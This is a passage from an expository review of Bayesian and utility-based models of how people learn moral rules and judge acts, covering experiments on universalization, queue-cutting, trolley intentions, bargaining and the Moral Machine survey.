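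So people's expectations about rules respond to evidence, but evidence may not have created them, because an innate expectation might be adjustable too. The expectations also changed surprisingly easily. By the standard formula, a learner who starts with no idea what share of rules are act-based and then meets 100 rules, all act-based, expects the next rule to be act-based with probability (100 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.99. Three exceptions lower that only to 0.96. If three rules in an experiment noticeably change people's answers, people are probably not pooling them with every rule they have ever learned. They may treat the experiment's rules as a separate system, as they might a foreign country's laws, or continue a pattern that the experimenter has started.

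### Acts that no rule mentions

No matter how many rules a child learns, they don't cover most possible acts. Mikhail and Nichols studied this problem together in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023). A learner can fill the gap with a closure principle, either natural liberty (whatever is not forbidden is permitted) or residual prohibition (whatever is not permitted is forbidden). Mikhail regards closure as part of the moral grammar, while Nichols explains belief in natural liberty by statistical learning in his 2021 book *Rational rules*. The evidence here is what the teacher chooses to say. A helpful teacher who knows all the rules will list the prohibitions if most things are allowed, and the permissions if most things are forbidden.

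Stegall and colleagues told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a book of only two rules for its mice. The rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns for half the participants and prohibited it for the other half. Participants then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6. The average rating was 1.9 in the group given two permissions and 5.7 in the group given two prohibitions, so two short rules were enough to reverse what participants assumed about a barn the rules didn't mention.

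Another 40 adults learned that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. On average, they thought the green barn was not forbidden. In a simpler version with 103 children aged four to six, those who heard about obligations tended to conclude the opposite. A four-year-old may take "you have to go there" to mean "and nowhere else", as parents often intend.

These experiments do not settle the argument between the two men. Adults choose between default principles based on evidence, as Nichols would expect. But a nativist can hold that both principles are innate and that experience only selects one.

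### Which groups a rule covers

A rule can also apply only to some people. In many societies it has been wrong to steal from one's own people but not from outsiders. Psychologists have often attributed such parochial rules to a tribal bias. Their evidence includes experiments in which children are told that one invented group, the Hibbles, eats red berries and another, the Glerks, eats purple ones. Most children then say it is not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry. On this account, people more or less automatically treat a group's habits as binding on its members.

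Partington and colleagues used the same creatures to test the size principle. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants, where roughly 35% of each group wore a ribbon. They then played a video that labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as "against the rule". Participants judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule too. The researchers varied only the size of the violators' group. Four violators in a row from a group that makes up 80% of the island are unremarkable, but four from a group that makes up 20% would be a suspicious coincidence unless the rule applied only to that group.

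Adults extended the rule to the other group in 28% of their judgements when the violators' group made up 20% of the island's population, and in 48% when it made up 80%. An automatic tribal bias can't explain the difference, because the groups' habits were the same in every condition.

The researchers then tested 120 children aged five to eight with the 20% and 80% groups. The seven- and eight-year-olds resembled the adults. They applied the rule to everyone, including a purple visitor called a Zorg, in 24% of the scored trials when the violators came from the small group and in over half when they came from the large one. The five- and six-year-olds applied it to everyone about 60% of the time in both conditions. They showed some sensitivity to group size when they stated the rule in their own words, but in their judgements they mostly assumed that a rule is for everybody. (The scored trials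 leave out 22% of the total, in which children did not apply the rule even to another member of the violators' group.)

The younger children's answers fit Marshall and colleagues' finding that young children in several countries think even strangers have a duty to help. If small children start out inclusive, their later parochialism may come more from the evidence adults provide than from inborn tribalism. But an experiment with ribbons provides only modest support for this conclusion. Partington and colleagues point out that people may bring different priors to morally serious rules, and cite evidence that children treat moral rules as more inclusive than conventions.

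### Can a prior explain any result?

Partington and colleagues also compared the answers with those of an unbiased Bayesian learner, which starts with equal priors for the parochial and inclusive rules. If the violators' group makes up a share s of the island, four violations favour the parochial rule by a factor of (1/s)⁴, which is 625 to 1 for the 20% group. People gave far more inclusive answers than this learner would. The last column of the table gives the prior odds in favour of an inclusive rule that the model would need to match the adults' answers.

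| Violators' group as a share of the island | Adults' inclusive judgements | Unbiased model | Prior odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | less than 1% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 6% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 48% | 29% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 70% | 50% | 2.3 to 1 |

Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior bias towards inclusive rules. Critics of Bayesian psychology, including Bowers and Davis, object to this kind of inference. Jones and Love (2011) argue that a modeller's other assumptions often explain more than Bayes' rule does, and Marcus and Davis (2013) argue that modellers choose those assumptions to suit each experiment. The objection has some force here, because some prior could have produced any percentage of inclusive answers. The size principle always favours the narrower rule, so anyone who ends up preferring the inclusive one must have started with a prior in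 its favour, as Partington and colleagues say.

But a prior should not depend on which evidence people are about to see. The researchers assigned participants to conditions at random, so one prior should fit all four rows, and none does. Odds of 2.3 to 1 correctly predict about 49% for the 80% group, but only 13% for the 50% group and less than 1% for the 20% group. In their 2020 analysis, Partington and colleagues tried odds of up to 200 to 1. Odds of 200 to 1 predict 24% for the smallest group, which is nearly right, but 93% for the 50% group, which is far off. The simple model is therefore falsifiable. It makes a definite prediction about how strongly people respond to group size, and people respond much less than it predicts.

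Assuming that people's priors differ could make the model fit the table, but the same assumption could make it fit any percentages that rose with group size. If everyone picks the more probable rule, the table implies that 28% of people start with odds above 625 to 1 for an inclusive rule, 39% with odds above 16 to 1, and so on, which is possible.

Another way to repair the model is to change its likelihood, since people may doubt that the video picked its four violators independently and at random. If they give the four examples together only as much weight as 0.6 of a single random draw, equal priors predict 28%, 40% and 47% for the three conditions with two groups, almost exactly what adults answered. Most of the apparent inclusive bias would then be caution about the evidence. Only the 100% condition, where the model would predict 50% rather than 70%, would still suggest a bias. Experimenters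 could test the two explanations by telling participants how the violators were chosen. Cautious learners should become more parochial when told that the choice was random, whereas a strong prior for inclusive rules would not depend on this information.

Modellers also choose which hypotheses the learner considers. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes a Bayesian model of infants who hear three-syllable strings in which the first two syllables match and the last is "di". With ten syllables to choose from, each pattern alone allows about 100 strings and both together allow about 10, so the size principle favours the combination. According to the paper, the model's success depends on including the combination as a separate hypothesis. Partington and colleagues' model has two hypotheses, but some children stated rules that match neither, such as that only certain Glerks may not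 wear hats.

The best reply to the critics comes from experiments that manipulate or measure the prior. Ayars and Nichols gave participants a different history of rules and predicted which way their answers would move, which is the kind of test that Griffiths and colleagues ask for. Tan and Ong measured the prior directly in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. Their 200 American participants read about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops some paper, each watched by an onlooker who might object. Some participants estimated the probabilities needed for the calculation, such as how likely it was that a rule existed and how likely people were to comply if it did. Others said what they would conclude after seeing what the people did. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to the first group's estimates and compared the results with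 the second group's conclusions.

The researchers tried several models of how rules affect behaviour. The numbers are correlations between predicted and actual conclusions, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Rules affect both desires and actions | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Rules and desires affect actions independently | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Rules affect actions only by changing desires | 0.98 | 0.83 |
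| Desires only | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Rules only | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The models correctly predicted the direction of people's inferences. Seeing someone leave a tray made participants less confident that there was a rule against it, and seeing an onlooker object made them more confident again. Because the priors were measured in advance, this result is much better evidence for the models than a fit with adjustable priors would be.

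Tan and Ong's results are weaker evidence about which model people use. The full model did best in the litter story, but in the tray story it did no better than a model without any rules. The tray result is hard to reconcile with participants' own estimates, which showed that they thought rules affected both what people want and what they do. Tan and Ong suspect that people differ in how they understand rules, which averages would hide. Many participants were also sure that the rule existed before they saw anyone act, so seeing people comply could hardly make them surer. An unfamiliar society would have been a better test, and simulations of artificial agents that infer rules can provide such a society.

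### Agreement as evidence

People usually treat a moral claim like "stealing is wrong" as true for everyone, but one like "don't marry your cousin" as true only by the standards of a particular society. May reports that Nichols compares learning this difference to learning about the seasons. A child in Australia may think that July is a winter month everywhere, until people in films call it a summer month. Those people are unlikely to be wrong about their own weather, so the child infers that whether July is a winter month depends on where one lives.

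Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that agreement can be evidence about whether a moral claim is universally true or merely relative. If people accept a universally true claim 90% of the time and a relative one half the time, then acceptance by five people out of five favours universality by 0.9⁵ to 0.5⁵, or about 19 to 1. Acceptance by only three of the five favours relativity by about 4 to 1. In several experiments, they found that people do use consensus to infer whether a claim is universally true. Participants who rejected universality still regarded very unusual positions as mistaken.

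The calculation assumes that the five people formed their opinions independently. If they all learned the claim from the same teacher, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. A learner who only counts how many people agree can therefore mistake a society's shared prejudice for a universal truth.

### Rules learned from feedback

People also learn rules from the consequences of their own choices. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), 130 people decided which of two groups of hostages to save. Both groups were always the same size, but pictures showed each as silhouettes spread over the spots of a die. The "correct" choice was the die with fewer spots for some participants and the die with more for others. After 30 choices with feedback, participants made 20 without it and kept following the rule. Those who learned to choose fewer spots did so 94% of the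 time with feedback and 97% without.

A second experiment, with 240 new participants, made the groups unequal in size once the feedback had stopped. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that when the learned rule pointed to the smaller group, choices moved away from it by more than a standard deviation, towards saving more people. These participants had a small δ in the utility −δ·D(a) for breaking a rule. This is unsurprising, since a rule about spots on dice gives nobody a reason to let hostages die. Participants may never have considered it a moral rule at all, only a way of getting the experimenter's approval. The experiments show that feedback can determine how people choose between equally good options. They provide little evidence about rules that people believe in, and ordinary trial-and-error learning would explain the results as well as Bayesian inference does.

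*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* used more realistic choices in 13 dilemmas. Around half the participants began by following a moral rule, and the rest by weighing costs and benefits. Participants learned more from good outcomes when they had weighed costs and benefits than when they had followed a rule. This is probably because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy that applies to every dilemma, while each dilemma involved a different rule. Success with one rule, such as a rule about lying, gives little reason to trust another, such as a rule about stealing.

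May thinks that children need this kind of experience as well as instruction. Parents say "don't lie" without listing the exceptions, and children discover later that nobody gets punished for white lies. May also challenges Nichols to explain the wide rules that people do learn. Many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Under the size principle, children can learn wide rules if they hear enough examples of such failures, but a full theory would have to show that they hear enough.

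Nichols's account also does not easily explain why adults' attitudes change. The evidence in his account is mostly what parents and society count as a violation, which May says is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. American opinion of gay people improved within a few decades across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so generational replacement can account for only a small part of the change. May doubts that some authority had told people to apply old rules more widely. More probably, they found out that a child, friend or colleague they loved was gay, and could not reconcile that with condemning other gay people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model includes a mechanism for such a change, internal alignment, but the size principle does not provide one because these people did not need to see new examples of what breaks a rule.

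## Experiments on how people judge particular acts

A person who has learned a rule against harming others still has to judge particular acts, and two acts that do the same harm can seem very different. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) describe someone who raises a hand and hits a woman who has just got up from her chair. People may blame this person more if the person meant to hit her than if the person was too eager to answer a question. Observers can't see an intention directly, so a model has to include how they infer it before it can predict their verdict.

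### Inferring an intention

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, propose that observers ask which outcomes made a difference to a person's choice. They apply this idea to trolley problems. In the standard case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can throw a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man.

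The model first finds the action with the highest expected utility for Hank. It then removes outcomes from his decision problem and solves it again. If his best action changes, he intended the outcome; otherwise it was a side effect. The intention is the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test. Suppose Hank assigns a utility of 5 to saving the five, −1 to the man's death, and −0.1 to the effort of throwing the switch.

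| Outcome removed | Utility of throwing the switch | Utility of doing nothing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 | 0 | Throw |
| The man's death | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 0 | Throw |
| Saving the five | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 | 0 | Do nothing |

Hank therefore intended to save the five but not to kill the man. In a variant called the loop track, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man. Without the collision, Hank would have no reason to throw the switch, so he intended to hit the man. He still did not intend the man's death, because the collision would stop the trolley even if the man survived. Earlier research found that people consider throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track, although the same number of people live and die.

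None of this is Bayesian yet, because the calculation assumes that the observer knows what Hank wants. Bayes' rule comes in when the observer has to infer that from what he does. Suppose an observer believes that 90% of people want to save as many lives as possible and 10% want to kill as many as possible, and that both kinds of people act on their wishes nine times in ten. (The paper uses the same 10%, but a more elaborate model of the noise.) If Hank diverts the trolley from five people towards one, the probability that he wanted to kill is

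(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.01.

If he diverts it from one person towards five, the probability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.50.

To get from the intention to a verdict, the model uses a weighted sum:

permissibility = 0.8 / (1 + exp(7(q − 0.3))) + 0.2 / (1 + exp(−0.3·L))

Here q is the probability that Hank intended harm, and L is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The formula gives 0.86 when Hank saves five people and one dies, and 0.20 when he saves one and five die. This last step is also not Bayesian, because its constants describe how much people care about intentions and lives and do not follow from the rules of probability.

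The researchers tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, in 11 combinations. Participants read that Hank had thrown the switch, and said whether this was permissible and whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank believed that all lives count equally or that only loved ones count.

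Participants found the act more permissible when it saved more lives and killed fewer people. They found it less permissible for Hank to kill his brother than to kill a stranger to save the same number of people. When he saved his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first, and they approved less as more strangers died. A rival model based only on the number of lives cannot explain why participants judged killing a brother differently from killing a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also plot a model based only on intentions, but they do not report how well either rival model fits.

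The full model's predictions correlate with the average answers at 0.97. The researchers fitted its five main parameters to those same answers and did not test it on new cases, which makes the correlation less impressive. A version with three parameters reached 0.95, which suggests that the fit does not depend on having many parameters.

The loop track would have been a harder test, but the researchers checked only that the model ranks it below the standard case. If hitting the man counts as harm, q is 1 and the formula gives 0.16, compared with 0.86 for the standard case. For the model to be right, people would have to condemn the loop track slightly more than killing five people to save one, which the formula puts at 0.20.

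### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Some acts seem wrong even though they harm nobody and the person means no harm. For example, one person's decision not to vote almost never changes an election, yet many people feel obliged to vote. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) attribute such judgements to universalization, in which people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same.

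The words "felt free" are important. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but it isn't wrong to be a dentist. If everyone merely felt free to become one, little would change, since most people have no interest in dentistry. The model therefore counts only the people who would act if they saw nothing wrong with it:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ·(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is everyone's total utility if nobody does the act, and U(n) is the total if all n interested people do it. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference between these totals affects the verdict, and β sets how lenient people are when the totals are equal. The formula applies a softmax choice rule to two imaginary worlds. It has no prior or posterior, so it is a utility calculation and not Bayesian inference.

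Levine and colleagues' model assumes that people can infer the right principle to universalize from a single act, but it does not explain how, and Bayesian inference could still help with this problem. When John uses a new fishing hook on 17 July, for example, the principle might be that everyone may use the hook, that everyone named John may, or that everyone may use it on 17 July.

To distinguish universalization from other explanations, the researchers used threshold problems, in which an act is harmless unless many people do it. In their main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake. A powerful new hook does no damage if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others have no interest in catching more fish, while in another they would all like to but hold back because they worry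 about the fish.

John's act has the same actual effect in both versions, yet 76% of participants accepted it in the first and only 44% in the second. Participants might have reasoned that if everyone else refrains from using the hook, there must be a norm against it. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the others kept to traditional methods in every version, and varied whether heavy use of the hook would harm the fish at all.

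| Model | Others not interested | Others interested, heavy use kills the fish | Others interested, heavy use is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| What John's act will actually cause | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Whether one more hook matters if all the others use theirs | Acceptable | Acceptable, since the fish are already doomed | Acceptable |
| A norm inferred from the others' restraint | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |
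| Universalization | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Participants who accepted the act | 76% | 44% and 51% | 93% |

Only universalization predicts the whole pattern. A third experiment tested whether people care about everyone's welfare in the imagined world or only about John's. In a new story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, but acceptance of his plan still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen were also interested in the oil. So participants considered more than whether John's plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, which is the test some followers of Kant suggest.

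The formula can reproduce the averages of 76% and 44% exactly if the utility is 1 with fish and 0 without, τ is 1.39 and β is −1.15. But hardly anyone may have those probabilities, so the averages don't show that everyone is moderately affected by what others would like to do. In a fourth experiment, each participant judged the hook six times, with between 0 and 19 other people interested. Of the 350 people in the analysis, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their answers, and their acceptance fell most steeply when enough people were interested to kill the fish.

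For this group, the model fitted better when the researchers replaced the story's sharp threshold with other participants' estimates of the damage. This supports the model, since universalizers should respond to the harm they expect and not to the exact numbers in the story. Some of those who always objected may have done so because they expected harm, not because they were following a rule. About 15% of the people who gave estimates thought that even one hook would do harm.

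The evidence that children universalize is weaker. The researchers told 191 children aged four to eleven about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Children who first heard that no other child wanted a stone were more likely to say taking one was okay than children who first heard that all the other children wanted one. But of the 180 children who judged two such stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the direction the model predicts, and 11 in the opposite direction.

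### When may someone jump the queue?

In the story of the hook, participants had to work out a verdict without a rule. Much more often there is a rule, and the question is whether the case is an exception. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule that one must wait in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept 301 after an attention check. Each participant read about people who wanted to go straight to the front at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Across all the stories, people had 25 different reasons for skipping the line.

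Participants said whether each person could cut in. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how the act would affect the person cutting in and various people in the line, and how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same. Finally, they rated how likely the situation was to arise.

About 89% of participants accepted cutting in line when a diabetic urgently needed sugar, 85% when a customer had dropped a spoon, 56% for a refill of tap water, 31% for another soda and 21% for a sandwich. The rule that people may cut in unless they want what everyone is queuing for explains the judgements about the spoon and the sandwich. It doesn't explain why most participants would let the diabetic cut in to buy something, or why only 31% would let in a customer who just had questions about a catering order.

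Awad and colleagues argue that such graded results show people are not applying a simple rule. The averages alone cannot show this, because acceptance would also be 56% if 56% of people applied a rule that allows tap water and the rest applied one that forbids it.

Participants' ratings of what would happen if everyone did the same correlated with their verdicts more strongly than any other rating did. This fits universalization but is weak evidence for it, because participants gave both answers themselves, and those who already disapproved might have imagined worse consequences. The stories about the hook are better evidence because the researchers changed the consequences and the verdicts changed accordingly.

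Participants seem to have considered the benefit to the person cutting in as well as the harm to others. At the airport, 59% would let through someone whose flight leaves in 20 minutes, but only 19% would let through someone whose flight leaves in three hours, even though both would delay the line equally. The researchers conclude that participants generally thought only about the harm to others, because the benefit seemed not to matter in their statistical test. But the test compared people who had rated the same scenario differently, so it could easily have missed the effect of a need that almost everyone recognised.

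The final version of the paper, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (2024), describes a model that predicts each participant's verdicts. The simpler of the model's two forms turns the participant's rating of each reason into a vote, based on what most people who gave a similar rating decided. For example, if most people who thought that the last person in line would suffer badly said no, that rating counts as a vote for no. The model leaves out the rating of the benefit to the person cutting in and follows the majority of the other six votes. If the votes are tied, it uses the most common answer for that location.

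Neither version uses Bayes' rule or adds up utilities. They are deterministic, and Awad and colleagues name a probabilistic version as future work.

The researchers trained the model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, five times over.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues' model (simpler version) | 78.7% |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 78.7% |
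| Random forest, also built from decision trees | 76.5% |
| An ensemble of 100 neural networks | 71.7% |
| Support vector machine | 71.2% |

The model only ties with the best of the standard methods, although the paper says it outperforms them. A more revealing baseline is guessing the majority's answer for each scenario, which would be right about 72% of the time according to the response shares in the paper's appendix. The two weakest methods do no better than that, so beating them means little. Using participants' own ratings improves accuracy over this baseline by about seven percentage points, and the model cannot predict a person's verdict without that person's ratings.

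### Imagining a bargain

Awad and colleagues regard universalization as one way of asking what everybody could agree to. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tests agreement more directly. In its story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue, and Hank cannot ask the neighbour first. The researchers propose that people imagine Hank and the neighbour bargaining. If the offer is large enough to compensate the neighbour, people conclude that he would agree and that Hank may break the rule against interfering with other people's property.

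In the first experiment, 360 people judged ten kinds of damage. Each person saw either one offer of between $100 and $1 million or a threat to kill Hank's son. People judged the act more acceptable when the offer was larger and less acceptable when the damage was greater. A strict rule predicts neither effect, but a model that maximises total welfare predicts both, as does one in which Hank cares about his neighbour.

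A second experiment distinguished between these explanations. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve. He had also read that another stranger's house, Carol's, had been painted by accident. If participants wanted to do the most good, they should have told Hank to give the money to charity. If they thought he should simply be kind to people whose houses had changed colour, they should have treated Carol and Steve equally. Of 163 participants, 42% said that Hank should take the money and give some of it to Steve alone, 42% said that he should refuse, and only 2% said that he should give it to charity. Nobody chose to pay Carol alone. This is good evidence that many people thought Hank owed something to Steve because he needed Steve's agreement.

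It is less clear whether people imagine bargaining with the actual neighbour or with a reasonable person in his place. When Levine and colleagues described the neighbour as unreasonable and likely to refuse, fewer participants favoured taking the money and sharing it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

In the first experiment, 60% of participants rejected every proposal they saw. Acceptance rarely exceeded 50%, except when the life of Hank's son was at stake. The bargaining model describes the 40% who accepted at least one proposal. Like universalization, it compares what people would gain and lose in an imaginary situation, without using Bayes' rule. An observer who had to infer the neighbour's price from his past behaviour would also need Bayesian inference.

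### Inferring motives from several choices

The utility Bayesian model of Stanley and colleagues makes inferences of this kind, and it did well at predicting how people learn about computer-controlled characters. Participants in the study predicted what someone would do next but did not judge whether it was right. The model belongs with the others because a moral judgement often depends on the person's motive, which a single choice rarely reveals.

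In each round, a chooser picks one of two ways to pay themselves and another player between 1 and 5 units. One form of the model's utility function is

U = a·x + b·y − c·max(y − x, 0) − d·max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other player's. The weight a measures self-interest, b altruism, c envy at being behind and d guilt at being ahead. The full function also raises each payoff and each difference to a power. The observer has a normal prior over each weight, and the likelihood comes from the utility function combined with a softmax choice rule.

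Suppose someone chooses 3 for each player over 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player. A generous person with a = 1 and b = 0.6 values the equal split at 4.8 and the unequal one at 4.6. A person with no altruism but some guilt, with a = 1 and d = 0.4, values them at 3 and 2.8. The difference is 0.2 in both cases, so the choice gives no evidence for one motive over the other.

A choice between 3 units for each player and 3 for the chooser with 5 for the other player is more informative. The generous person gives the other player 5 with probability 0.77, while the guilty person, who feels no envy, is indifferent. If the observer starts at even odds and sees the chooser give the other player 5, the probability that the chooser is generous rises to 0.61.

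When people played against one another, they disliked being ahead more than being behind, but observers initially expected the opposite. An observer can therefore follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still misjudge a person's motives at first, because their prior about people in general is wrong.

### What invented stories can show

All these experiments except Stanley and colleagues' games use vignettes, short stories in which the researcher controls every detail. Vignettes are good for showing which variable changes a verdict. When the lake, hook and outcome stay the same and only the other fishermen's wishes differ, those wishes must be what makes John's act less acceptable. Levine and colleagues used stories about Hank that they call "fantastical", partly so that participants could not rely on remembering a verdict on a similar case.

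Such control makes the vignettes less realistic. Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dynamics*, point out that vignettes traditionally state what the protagonist does and thinks, whereas in life observers usually have to work out both. The trolley experiment leaves Hank's aim open, but the story of the hook states that nobody else will use it. Universalization is easiest to detect in that situation, but the situation hardly ever occurs. A real fisherman could not be sure that nobody else would use the hook, and would have an ordinary reason to hold back because others might follow him.

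Many participants also failed questions that checked whether they had understood and accepted the story, so the researchers excluded 394 of 1,000 people from the first experiment on the hook and half of the 700 in the fourth. The exclusions were reasonable because someone who expects the others to copy John is judging a different act. But the 27% figure describes only people who accepted an unusual premise, and the proportion in the general population could be higher or lower.

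Vignettes also provide little evidence of how people act. No participant in these studies gave up a larger catch or missed a flight, and people who condemn John might well buy the hook themselves.

A good fit also does not guarantee good predictions about cases that participants were not given. Awad and colleagues' model learns separately from the answers to each of its 25 reasons, so it cannot predict answers to a 26th, such as feeling faint while pregnant. The universalization model does better. With the same values of τ and β, it fitted the answers of people who read that the fish would die out at 7 hooks and those of people who read that the number was 13.

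### Could one mind use all these models?

Each model fails to predict the effect that another explains. John intends no harm and causes no deaths, so the 2015 formula gives his act 0.81 whether or not the other fishermen are interested. Universalization cannot explain why throwing the switch seems worse with the loop track than with the ordinary side track, because the same number of lives would be saved in either case if everyone felt free to throw it.

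People may therefore use several methods. In one of their 2020 experiments, Levine and colleagues gave participants a list of wrongs and asked which explanations were convincing. For threshold problems, participants endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses and the harm explanation in only 20%. For acts such as hitting someone, they endorsed the harm explanation in 90%. The same people evidently find different reasons convincing in different cases, although recognising a good reason is easier than using it to reach a verdict.

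Awad and colleagues suggest that people follow rules quickly and automatically, but think slowly about outcomes or agreement when a rule might have an exception. Their experiment doesn't test this difference in speed. Half the participants rated the consequences before giving any verdicts, which should have encouraged slow thinking, but their verdicts did not differ reliably from the other half's in any of the 25 scenarios. The researchers suspect that everyone had already considered the consequences. If so, participants did not judge even the easy cases automatically. Resource-rational contractualism, which draws on these experiments, attributes the reliance on quick rules to the effort that slow thinking takes.

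Another possibility is that different people use different methods. Most participants never changed their answers about the hook, and most rejected every offer to Hank, but these were separate samples, so the results don't show whether the people who refuse to universalize are also the ones who refuse to bargain. If each person had a fixed style, a hierarchical model that estimates a single set of weights per person might predict verdicts across all the stories. If people instead switch methods from case to case, a model also has to predict when they switch, which Levine and colleagues call the "strategy selection problem".

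A model that combined all the methods with adjustable weights could fit almost any set of average verdicts. To test it fairly, researchers would have to give the same people stories about trolleys, hooks and queues, estimate each person's weights from some of the stories, and predict that person's verdicts on the rest.

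## Predicting choices in the Moral Machine survey

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind, though with only one type of story. They estimated each person's weights from eight answers and used them to predict that person's next five. The answers came from the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016.

### The survey and its findings

Each dilemma shows pictures of two outcomes. A self-driving car can stay on course and kill one group of one to five characters, or swerve and kill another. The 20 possible characters include a girl, an elderly man, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. One group may be inside the car, or both may be pedestrians, who cross either legally or against the signal. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

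Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one is entirely random, and the other 12 include two for each of six dimensions: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. A gender dilemma might be a choice between two male doctors and two female doctors. In every dilemma the program also randomly varies who dies if the car stays on course, whether anyone is a passenger, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

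In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each of nine factors, they calculated how much more likely respondents were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaged over the dilemmas' other features. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. For age, the difference in probability was 0.49. Because exactly one group survives each dilemma, this means respondents spared the younger group about three times in four.

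The researchers then sorted 130 countries by these nine preferences and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Respondents in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries, cared more than others about sparing women and less about sparing humans over pets. Respondents' age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference by comparison, and none of these traits reversed a preference.

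These results are averages, so they don't show whether a visitor who has saved the elderly twice will do so a third time. Kim and colleagues wanted to answer this kind of question.

### From characters to utilities

Kim and colleagues describe each outcome with 24 counts. These record how many of each character it saves, along with circumstances such as how many of them are crossing on red. If every count had its own weight, an answer about old men would provide no evidence about old women. The researchers therefore convert the counts into 18 abstract features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor", using a table A of ones and zeros that lists which character has which feature:

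features = A × counts

If an outcome saves two old men and one old woman, "old" is 3, "male" is 2 and "female" is 1. The respondent's weights on these features determine the utility of each outcome, as in Anna's case. For two options, the softmax choice rule with β fixed at 1 then gives

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(swerve) − U(stay))))

Nothing is lost by fixing β, because doubling all of someone's weights has the same effect on their choices as doubling β.

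Suppose Dina's weights are 1.0 on being human, 0.5 on being young and −0.8 on crossing on red (again, the numbers are invented). Swerving would save two adults crossing on red, while staying on course would save one child crossing legally.

U(swerve) = 2 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

U(stay) = 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.1)) = 0.25

If the adults had also been crossing legally, the probability would have been 0.62.

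The formula assumes that features add up. Each adult crossing on red is worth 0.2 to Dina, so it would take eight of them to outweigh the child, although no group in the survey has more than five members. Crossing on red also lowers a child's utility by as much as an adult's. If Dina excuses children who ignore the signal but not adults, the model cannot represent this without a separate feature for children crossing on red.

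The survey provides less evidence about trade-offs between number and attributes such as age than its size suggests. In dilemmas about species, age, gender or social status, both groups have the same number of characters, so respondents choose between two adults and one child mainly in the one random dilemma per session. Most of the evidence about how many adults respondents weigh equally with one child comes indirectly from comparing the effect of age in some dilemmas with the effect of number in others, assuming that the two effects are additive.

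*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that respondents may not be choosing by utility. This matters for prediction only if their choices don't fit the formula. Someone might always save the larger group and consider age only when the numbers are equal. Weights of 50 on being human and 5 on being young would predict this person's choices more than 99% of the time, even though the person isn't adding up utilities. The formula does worse with rules that have exceptions, such as Dina's excuse for children.

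### What the group contributes

Each respondent has 18 weights but gives only 13 answers in a session, each a choice between two options. This is far too little to estimate each person's weights separately, so the model relies on a hierarchical prior:

w(i) ~ Normal(w(g), Σ(g))

Here w(i) is the list of respondent i's weights and w(g) is the group norm. The covariance matrix Σ(g) contains the variance of each weight across the group's members and the covariance of each pair of weights.

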